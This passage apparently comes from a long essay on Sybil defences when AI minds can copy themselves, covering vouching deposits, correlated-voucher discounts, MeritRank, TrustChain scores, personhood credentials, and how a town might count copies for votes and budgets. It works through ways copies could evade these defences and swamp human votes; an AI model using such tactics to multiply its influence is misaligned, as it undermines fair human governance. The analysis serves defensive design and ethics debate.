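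Idena's tests kept out bots, but not what Ohlhaver and colleagues call "humans acting like bots". An attacker could likewise hire people to take in-person tests and let copies use the accounts the rest of the time. Such tests therefore limit the number of Sybil identities to the number of people willing to sell their place. This limit is real, but it depends on how poor or indifferent the participants are, which can't be determined mathematically.

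### Making vouchers liable

Another approach is to punish people who vouch for fakes. Suppose Bob puts down a deposit *D* whenever he vouches for a newcomer. If the system discovers that the newcomer is a Sybil identity, it keeps the deposit and closes Bob's account, which is worth *A* to him. The chance of discovery is *d*, and Bob gains *G* from a false vouch if nobody discovers it. A false vouch then pays on average when

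(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × (*D* + *A*), or *G* > *d* / (1 − *d*) × (*D* + *A*).

Suppose Bob values his account at $2,000, because it holds years of friendships and he isn't allowed to open another. An attacker values a copy's account at its replacement cost, which might be $20 for a new one. The table assumes a deposit of $100 and shows how large the gain from a false vouch must be to make it profitable. The last column assumes that only accounts with a two-year record may vouch, and uses the earlier estimate of $936 for building such an account.

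| Chance of discovery | Bob | Copy with a new account | Copy with a two-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $233 | $13 | $115 |
| 20% | $525 | $30 | $259 |
| 50% | $2,100 | $120 | $1,036 |

A one-in-five chance of discovery would stop Bob from accepting a $500 bribe, but an attacker would risk a new copy for anything over $30. The deposit deters both equally, because the money is worth the same to each. The threat of losing the account deters mainly Bob, because the attacker can replace a lost copy. Requiring a long record reduces this difference, though copies can build their records in parallel.

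A larger deposit would deter copies more, but it would also discourage honest people from vouching. Suppose the system wrongly judges 2% of honest newcomers to be fake. Each vouch then costs Bob an average of $42 (2% of $2,100), and he gets only a friend's thanks in return. He will probably vouch for close friends and refuse everyone else, so honest newcomers who know few members will struggle to join.

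An attacker can also turn the penalty against honest members. The attacker has a copy befriend an established rival, waits for the rival to vouch for the copy, then lets the copy get caught. The rival is removed, while the attacker loses only a copy that is easy to replace.

Timing is another weakness. If Bob gets his deposit back after a year, copies can behave well for 13 months. Jia Tan behaved well for more than two years at XZ Utils.

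*Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) proposes holding AI agents liable for the delegates they appoint to act for them. It is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. An agent's delegates split its trust score equally, so if it scores 0.3 and has ten delegates, each gets 0.03. If any delegate commits fraud, the appointing agent's score falls to zero.

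Fraud here means signing conflicting entries in one's transaction record. A delegate that cheats its customers but keeps consistent records would not trigger the penalty. An operator can also avoid the rule by starting its copies as separate agents and never declaring that one acts for another.

### Discounting related vouchers

Ten vouches from people who have nothing in common are better evidence than ten from members of one household. *Decentralized Society* (Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin, 2022) applies this idea to "soulbound" tokens, which are non-transferable digital records that list an identity's commitments, credentials and affiliations (*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*). The paper suggests giving less weight to voters whose tokens are highly correlated. A system could treat people who vouch the same way.

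Survey statisticians have a formula that shows how this might work. If *V* people resemble one another with an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide as much information as

*V* / (1 + (*V* − 1) × *ρ*)

unrelated people. Suppose a newcomer needs vouchers with a combined weight of three. (The correlations in the table are invented.)

| Vouchers | Average correlation | Combined weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
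| Ten copies with nearly identical records | 0.9 | 1.1 | Refused |
| Five honest colleagues | 0.5 | 1.7 | Refused |
| Three honest people with nothing in common | 0 | 3.0 | Admitted |
| Ten copies with varied records | 0.2 | 3.6 | Admitted |

As the number of vouchers grows, their combined weight approaches 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.9, even a million copies have a combined weight of only about 1.1. A group with an average correlation above one third cannot reach a weight of three at any size. This fixes the main flaw in simple counting rules, where more copies always meant more vouches.

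The discount replaces the scarcity assumption with the assumption that one actor's identities will look alike. Copies can avoid the discount by building different records. For example, one can join a chess club in Leeds while another contributes to open-source software. An honest group can't do the same, because its members do share an employer or a village. The rule can therefore penalise honest communities while admitting a well-prepared attacker.

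The system could also look for accounts that keep vouching for the same newcomers. But if the attacker has 1,000 copies inside and picks ten at random to vouch for each new one, any two of them will vouch for the same newcomer only about once in 11,100 admissions. Five colleagues at a small company would vouch for the same people far more often.

Copies of one model might still write alike or make similar mistakes, but so would assistants that run on the same model for unrelated people.

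### Scoring by independent paths

Some reputation systems measure how trust reaches a participant, as well as how much arrives. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, start random walks from a trusted participant and follow the ratings that people give one another for their work. A participant's score depends on how often the walks arrive there. The researchers identify three ways to exploit such scores with Sybil identities:

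- In a **cycle**, the identities rate one another in a loop, so a walk that enters keeps visiting them.
- In a **chain**, each identity rates the next, so all of them receive some reputation.
- In a **parallel attack**, many identities each receive the same trust, as in the maximum-flow example where Malory's copies all passed using the same three units.

Counting only a walk's first visit to each participant prevents loops from raising a score. To stop parallel attacks, MeritRank divides each participant's ratings by the total they have given, so each copy receives less when a participant rates more of them. To limit chains, it ends a walk with some probability at every step.

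Suppose that probability is 0.4, as in most of the experiments, and that the first copy in a chain has a score of *q*. The next copy can score at most 0.6*q*, the one after that 0.36*q*, and so on. However long the chain becomes, the total can't exceed

*q* + 0.6*q* + 0.36*q* + … = *q* / 0.4 = 2.5*q*.

MeritRank also reduces a participant's score if nearly all the walks that reach them pass through one other participant. This targets groups of copies connected to everyone else through a single participant.

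Nasrulin and colleagues tested these measures on almost three years of activity among 2,057 participants in the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a digital currency. In the simulated attack, one of the ten participants with the highest reputations created dozens of Sybil identities. Ending walks early limited the attacker's gain, and the penalty for depending on one route reduced it further.

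Making old ratings fade helped the attacker, although it seems a natural defence against one that keeps replacing its friends. Fading gives new ratings more weight, and the attacker could add new identities every week. These eventually received more walks than honest participants did.

MeritRank limits how much extra reputation Sybil identities can gain, but it isn't meant to keep them out. The limit is a fixed multiple of what the attacker has earned from honest participants through real work. This guarantee is useful if the system rewards people for their work, since an attacker whose thousand copies all do real work has done a thousand copies' worth of it. It is much less useful in a vote, where the attacker should have one vote however much work it does.

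Copies can also avoid the penalty for depending on a single route. Suppose the penalty applies when at least 80% of the walks to a participant pass through one other participant. An attacker gets two humans to rate one copy each, and both copies then rate all the others. If about half the walks to those other copies pass through each of the two, the penalty doesn't apply to them.

The TrustChain proposal uses either MeritRank or maximum flow as one part of a trust score for AI agents. When two agents deal with each other, both sign a record of the transaction. An agent's score is

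connectivity × integrity × diversity.

Connectivity depends on how much trust reaches the agent from the seeds. Integrity is the share of the agent's own record that is complete and correctly signed, up to the first error. Diversity rises with the number of different agents the agent has dealt with and reaches its maximum at five. An agent scores zero if no trust reaches it, however good its record looks.

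This stops an isolated group of copies, but it does little once one of them has a link to the honest region. A copy can meet the integrity requirement just by keeping its own record in order, and the diversity requirement by dealing with five other copies.

Suppose 15% of the trust leaving the seeds can reach the attacker's copies. Iftode divides this by three to get a connectivity of 0.05, which is each copy's whole score. A thousand copies could all have this score with maximum flow, because the system tests each one separately.

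A score of 0.05 is also higher than it looks, because no agent except a seed can score above one third if developers follow the formula exactly. The formula divides by three, which is meant to require three independent paths for full credit, but the number it divides is a fraction that can't exceed 1.

The recommended setup also makes attack edges easy to create. A helper program beside each agent records the requests it sends to other agents, and the recipient's helper signs the other half of each record. That signature adds half a unit of trust from the recipient to the sender. Copies could therefore build up trust by sending honest agents thousands of ordinary requests, without persuading any humans. Developers could prevent this by counting only transactions in which the sender gives up something of value.

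### Protecting one community at a time

SybilLimit is designed to classify everyone in the network. Alvisi and colleagues suggest the smaller aim of giving a user a list of people in the community around her whom she can trust.

A random walk starts at Alice. At each step, it returns to her with probability *α* and otherwise moves to a random friend of the person it has reached. People in Alice's community receive most of the visits, because the walk seldom gets far before it returns. The method ranks everyone by their share of the visits divided by their number of friends, so that a copy can't rank highly just by having many links.

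Alvisi's team proved a guarantee for this method. Suppose Alice belongs to an honest community of *s* people with mixing time *t*, and *α* is 1/(10*t*). If the number of edges leaving the community is of smaller order than *s*/*t*, then for almost any choice of Alice within it, members of the community fill nearly all of the first *s* places on her list. (The theorem also assumes that the number of friends people have follows a power law, with many people having few friends and a few having very many.)

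The rest of the network doesn't have to be fast mixing, which removes one of SybilLimit's doubtful assumptions. On the Facebook network, the list was about as accurate with five attack edges per 100 honest friendships as SybilLimit was with one per 100. It also worked without first removing people who had few friends.

But the community must still have few links to outsiders, including honest ones. If it has 1,000 members and a mixing time of ten, *s*/*t* is 100, so it should have well under 100 edges to outsiders. Two copies with 50 friends each inside the community would be enough to reach 100.

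The attacker would have to repeat this in every community it wanted to enter. Entering a thousand such communities would take 100,000 attack edges, the same number as parity under SybilLimit. Local lists therefore don't add much to the number of attack edges needed for a full takeover, but they do limit the reach of a smaller attack, because copies with friends in Leeds gain little influence over Alice's list in Lyon.

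The method fails when each copy makes many human friends. In the team's simulation of the Renren attack, the list ranked a random honest person above a random fake only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

A personal list also has limited uses. It works if Alice wants 20 people to store her backups, because she needs only the top of her own list, but an election requires one list that everyone accepts.

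In *Sybil-Resilient Conductance-Based Community Growth* (2019), Poupko, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon ask how a democratic community can keep admitting newcomers without letting Sybil identities and their owners become too large a share of the members. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of personhood systems, describes the same group's related proposal for mutual sureties, in which people vouch for each other's identities, as one attempt to correct the weaknesses of a web of trust.

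In simplified form, the argument about growth works as follows. Suppose the community requires every member to have at least 15 links to other members and refuses any group of newcomers that would lower its conductance below *φ*. If it contains *B* copies, fewer than half of the members, they have at least 15*B* link ends between them. At least a share *φ* of these must lead to honest members, so the number of attack edges satisfies

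*g* ≥ 15 × *φ* × *B*, or *B* ≤ *g* / (15 × *φ*).

With *φ* at 0.02, each attack edge admits at most 3.3 copies. In a community with a million honest members, 100,000 attack edges would therefore admit at most 333,000 copies, or a quarter of the total membership. Copies would need 150,000 attack edges to reach one third, the point at which many distributed systems fail. Under SybilLimit, they could reach it with about 50,000.

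The community must also grow in small steps. The conductance rule detects a minority with few links to the majority. If enough copies joined at once to become the majority, the honest members would look like the isolated group.

Poupko and colleagues assume that honest people tend to distrust attackers and seldom link to them. (In another version of their argument, which uses a different measure of how well connected the graph is, they assume that the community contains few corrupt members.) If every copy had one human friend and 14 copy friends, about 7% of the copies' link ends would lead to honest people, well above the required 2%. The rule would then place no limit on the number of copies. A community could demand a higher conductance, but it would have to turn away honest families and villages with few outside ties.

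### Leaving uniqueness to an issuer

The most promising change is to stop using vouches to count participants. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives separate roles to the two kinds of credential that the First Person Project uses. A personhood credential from a trusted authority proves that its holder is a unique person and can also show basic attributes such as age. Relationship credentials from other participants record reputation and real-world interactions.

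The framework combines the two using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bob might prove to a forum that he holds a valid personhood credential and that three other holders know him, without revealing his name or theirs. *Personhood credentials* (2024) explains that a holder can also prove they haven't already used their credential with a particular service. Bob therefore can't use his to open a second account.

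Mutual vouching and human friendships no longer help copies multiply. A thousand copies can give one another a million relationship credentials, but each still needs a personhood credential to count as a participant. The number of attack edges, *g*, has no effect on the limit. If issuers make *f* false credentials and people lend or sell another *b*, at most

*f* + *b*

Sybil identities can get in.

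The limit is therefore only as reliable as the issuers' checks. *BioBind* (2026) concerns one point at which these checks can fail, when an issuer registers someone's face or another physical feature. The issuer has to search its records for a match, add the new entry and create a credential, all using the same scan. If an attacker could pass the search with one face and register another, the credential wouldn't show that its holder was unique, however well cryptography protected it afterwards.

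Using several issuers can also let one person take several places. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a personhood credential as confirming that someone is unique within the issuer's own "ecosystem", such as a company or university. Bob could have one from his employer and another from his university. If a service accepts ten issuers and can't tell when two credentials belong to the same person, someone eligible for all ten can take ten places. Issuers could compare their records to find duplicates, but they would then learn more about people's lives.

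National governments already try to keep one record per person. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a scheme based on the digital identity wallets that European Union countries must offer their residents. Bob's wallet sends his identity data to a single issuer, which gives him a fixed number of anonymous tokens. His browser gives one to each website that requires it. The website can check only that the token is valid. Even the issuer can't connect the token to Bob, because it signed the token without seeing its contents.

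In a given period, each person can appear on a website as at most *k* visitors. Ideally *k* would be one, but the technology for that isn't ready. Even a limit of *k* holds only once wallets stop people from using several pseudonyms with the issuer. The limit also applies per credential, and the law requires credentials to be unique only within each country, so someone who qualifies in two countries might get two sets of tokens.

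Porcelli deliberately allows people to let programs use their tokens. A copy can therefore enter with Bob's permission, and the website can't distinguish a copy that works for him from one that has paid him. If 5% of a million people rent out all their places, the attacker gets 50,000 places when *k* is one and 150,000 when it is three. More people may also be tempted when *k* is three, because they can rent out two places and keep one.

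A government could also attack the system itself by issuing credentials for people who don't exist, and a website that can't see who is behind a token would have trouble noticing. SybilGuard doubts that users worldwide would trust any single authority, which is part of its case for using social networks. If each country has its own authority, a global service has to trust all of them or exclude the citizens of countries whose authorities it doesn't trust.

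Vouches still help people decide whom to deal with, and copies can still exploit them to gain trust. A copy that rents Bob's credential could befriend a thousand people, collect a relationship credential from each and become one of the most trusted members of the forum. It would have only one vote, but it could have much influence over other members.

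## What should a vouching system count if copies are persons?

SybilGuard's model does not account for a copy that is a person. Yu and colleagues state that "By definition, a user is distinct" and divide users into honest human beings, who have one identity each, and malicious ones, whose identities all count as Sybil.

Suppose an AI mind makes a thousand copies of itself, each of them a person. Each copy opens one account, follows the rules and vouches only for those it trusts. If each copy is a user, all the accounts are honest, and a defence that keeps them out wrongly rejects a thousand people. If the user is instead the mind they were copied from, that user has a thousand identities, and the accounts look like a Sybil attack even though nobody has lied and nobody controls them all. SybilGuard did not have to choose between these descriptions, because human beings are easy to count.

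In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI could be a person even if it felt nothing. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they hold that personhood depends on having a sense of justice and being able to form and pursue an idea of a good life. They don't think current AI systems have these capacities. If future systems do, and can also copy themselves and merge again, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is any clear answer to how many persons such a system contains.

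Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, rejects the premise. She argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, so giving one legal personhood would damage both justice and democracy. If she is right, a voting system can keep treating the thousand copies as Sybil identities.

### What can one copy truthfully say about another?

A vouch can assert that someone is a person, that they haven't already enrolled, or that they are trustworthy. Someone who knows a human well can often judge all three at once, but with copies, one of these claims can be true when another is false.

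Suppose Ada is a person and Beth is her exact duplicate. Ada can truthfully say that Beth is a person too. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. But anyone who doubts that Ada is a person has the same reason to doubt that Beth is, so Ada's vouch won't convince them, and neither will more vouches from other copies.

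Whether Beth has already enrolled depends on what the system counts. If it allows one account per copy, Ada can truthfully vouch for Beth as long as Beth has no other account. If it allows only one per original mind, the vouch is false because Ada is already a member. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Under that proposal, Ada and Beth might be one agent an hour after the duplication and two agents ten years later. Outsiders would have to judge from behaviour, since nobody can yet read an AI's beliefs from its code.

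The number of persons can also change after someone has vouched. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that is one individual on Monday, a thousand on Tuesday and one again on Wednesday, with the memories of all thousand. A certification on the Ğ1 currency's register lasts two years, so if Ada certifies Beth on Tuesday and they merge on Wednesday, one person has two member accounts, even though Ada told the truth.

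Just after the duplication, Ada is well placed to judge whether Beth is trustworthy because she knows Beth's character as well as her own, though this knowledge goes out of date as their lives diverge. But if Ada is wrong about herself, she is also wrong about every other copy. The copies' vouches for one another all rest on the same evidence, so a discount for correlated vouchers would be justified even if every copy is sincere.

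The fairness of a vote or payout depends mainly on whether anyone has enrolled twice. No one can vouch that a member has enrolled only once until the community has decided whether copies count as separate persons.

### Dividing a town's budget

Suppose a town's residents are 10,000 humans and 1,000 copies of one AI mind. Of the copies, 100 have lasting human friends and the other 900 know only one another. The town wants to divide £10 million equally among everyone who counts. The last row assumes that 300 of the humans have no lasting friends.

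| Rule | Shares | Each human gets | Each copy gets | All copies get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every person counts | 11,000 | £909 | £909 | £909,091 |
| One share for all copies of a mind | 10,001 | £1,000 | £1 | £1,000 |
| Anyone with lasting human friends counts | 10,100 | £990 | £990 for 100, nothing for 900 | £99,010 |
| The same, with 300 friendless humans | 9,800 | £1,020 for 9,700, nothing for 300 | £1,020 for 100, nothing for 900 | £102,041 |

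The rules differ just as much if the residents vote on how to spend the money. A thousand copies that vote alike can overturn any human majority smaller than 5,500 to 4,500. A hundred can overturn only a majority smaller than 5,050 to 4,950, and a single shared vote matters only when the humans are almost exactly tied.

### Every person counts

If each copy is a person, refusing to count 999 of them excludes 999 people because of how they were created. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary AI whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Emma must live under laws and social rules but can't vote, own property or choose to enter a binding contract. She seems to have the same interest in political participation as a human in her position would.

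Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use Rawls's description of persons as "self-authenticating sources of valid claims". On this view, a resident's claim on the town counts because a person makes it, whether or not anyone vouches for them. SybilGuard's designers could accept a few mistaken rejections because someone refused by one participant could still store backups with others, but a person the town wrongly rejects loses £909 and a vote.

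But this rule rewards whoever makes the most copies. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who creates a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. In the town, 9,000 more copies would raise the copies' share of the budget from 9% to 50%. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would entitle a large enough majority of digital minds to control welfare payments and even the system of property rights.

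A defender of the rule can reply that the town should limit copying and still count everyone who exists. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect societies would restrict births, perhaps by requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child or by issuing a fixed number of permits. Similar limits on copying would then treat AIs no worse than humans.

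The limits on copying would have to be strict. If each copy may duplicate itself once a year, 1,000 copies become 16,000 in four years and outnumber the humans. Schwitzgebel considers making new copies wait seven years to vote, as immigrants often wait to apply for citizenship. In the town, this would only delay the copies' voting majority from the fourth year to the eleventh. A contributor to *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy among copied minds, objects that one vote per copy would lead to huge restrictions on legal copying, and that anyone rich enough to run copies would probably want to make them.

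Some people would also make copies illegally, and those copies would be persons who didn't choose how they were made. Bostrom and Shulman think there could be good practical reasons to limit such copies' political power, even if their moral status is equal. Limiting it would discourage illegal copying, but the town would no longer count every person equally.

### One share for all copies of one mind

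Giving all copies of a mind one share between them removes the reward for copying. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible change is to make people share their voting power with their copies. If humans would accept this rule for themselves, it seems fair to apply it to AIs.

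There is also a case for treating closely related copies as a group. We hold people responsible for what they did decades ago, although they may have changed a great deal since. Bostrom and Shulman note that two copies may be more alike than a person and their much younger self, so copies might share some rights and responsibilities.

This rule is much harsher on copies that want to live apart. Schwitzgebel's monster divides again on Thursday, and 200 of its thousand parts never rejoin the others. Schwitzgebel argues that if all the parts split one share, these 200 would be poor and underrepresented unless they agreed to merge, which "might resemble a death sentence". In the town, a copy that has lived independently for 20 years gets £1, the same as one made yesterday. If another copy makes a thousand more, each of these two gets about 50p, although neither had any say in the copying.

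The town could reduce this harm by treating votes and money differently. The case for making copies share is strongest for votes, because extra votes give copies power over everyone else. Each copy could still receive enough money to live on, which might not be much, since Shulman and Bostrom expect many digital minds to cost less to support than humans. But they also warn that rapid copying could soon exhaust the funds for a basic income, so the town would have to limit copying under this rule too.

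The town could also give copies separate shares once they have become different enough. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, an AI called Shriya duplicates herself. One Shriya works as a scientist while the other stays at home with their newborn, and they soon diverge. But someone planning to win votes by copying can make copies early and give them different lives, whatever degree of difference the town requires.

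It can also be hard to say which minds are copies. Schwitzgebel describes cases ranging from exact duplication to something like ordinary birth, where two AI parents create an infant that combines their features with some random variation. Someone could make a thousand near-duplicates, change each one slightly and call them children. A rule based strictly on shared origin would give human identical twins half a vote each, which nobody proposes.

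### Standing through relationships

The town could instead count people who have become part of its life, wherever they came from. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle that lets people give more consideration to those closely integrated into their communities than to remote strangers. They say most states presumably need some such principle to justify reserving most of their aid for their own people. The principle wouldn't exclude AIs that have become advisers, factory workers or personal assistants, who may be closer to us than humans on the other side of the world.

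Under this rule, the 100 copies with lasting human friends get the same share as a human. Relationships also explain why one copy can't simply replace another. Schwitzgebel suggests that someone married to one of two near-identical people loves that particular person, so the other would be no substitute if their spouse died.

This rule takes the most from people who already have the least. If 300 humans have no lasting friends, they lose their whole share, and everyone the rule still counts gains about £30. The copies that qualify depend on their human friends for their income, so they may be afraid to disagree with those friends.

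The philosopher Mary Anne Warren's view of relationships doesn't support excluding the friendless either. As Bostrom and Shulman explain it, she holds that relationships can raise a being's moral status, so a pet may count for more than its own abilities would justify. But she also holds that certain psychological capacities are enough for moral status without any relationships, so someone with those capacities and no friends is still a person.

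A defender could reply that the town is only choosing its members, as every country does, and isn't judging who is a person. The town could count every human resident automatically and ask only copies to show that they have lasting friends. The 300 humans would keep their shares, but the rule would now depend on how someone came into existence. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing many human groups, so anyone who relies on one should look critically at that history.

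### When nobody knows whether copies are persons

The town may have to divide the money before anyone has settled whether copies are persons. Schwitzgebel considers giving AIs weighted rights. If there is a 15% chance that they deserve full rights, each could have 15% of a vote. If the town divided the budget this way, the 1,000 copies would get 150 shares between them, or about £148 per copy, while each human would get £985.

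Schwitzgebel finds this compromise unsatisfactory. If the copies are persons, it makes them second-class citizens, and if they aren't, the town has spent almost £148,000 on machines with no interests of their own. He prefers to avoid creating AIs whose status is unclear, though he admits that this policy could block valuable technology and that companies and governments probably wouldn't coordinate well enough to enforce it.

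### Whom do graph defences and in-person meetings leave out?

A graph defence accepts accounts that are well connected to the honest region, rather than applying any of these rules. Those connections may have little to do with whether the account holders are persons or have human friends of their own.

Suppose each of the 100 befriended copies has one human friend and links to nine of the other 900 copies. If the town used SybilLimit and it accepted about ten identities per attack edge, all 1,000 copies could get in. If the 900 linked to nobody, none of them would get in. The 900 would be the same persons in both cases, with no human friends in either.

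A widower who has lived in the town for 50 years and outlived his friends might fail the same test. Setting a minimum number of links, as the SybilLimit paper recommends, would make it even harder for him to pass.

Newly made minds have the same problem, because they have no friends on their first day. A human baby has none either, but its parents can register its birth. A new copy could rely on links to its maker or its maker's friends, but it might want to get away from them. In Schwitzgebel's example, a scientist who hates housework creates a duplicate of herself to do it. The duplicate is miserable and can't leave to start a life of her own. If only people close to the scientist had vouched for the duplicate, she could lose her place in the system by leaving.

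Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to making AIs prove that they are sentient, because those left out would have to supply proof they have no way to get. Vouching can put isolated people in a similar position, since they may need friends inside the system to join it but be unable to make those friends until they join. But people can make friends over time, whereas an AI might never be able to prove that it is sentient.

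Requiring people to meet in person doesn't solve the problem, because it counts bodies rather than persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that existing political theories assume that persons have bodies and can't be in two places at once. Pseudonym parties rely on the same assumption, so they would exclude every copy, including the 100 with lasting friends in the town. If the organisers admitted robots, one mind controlling ten robots could collect ten tokens.
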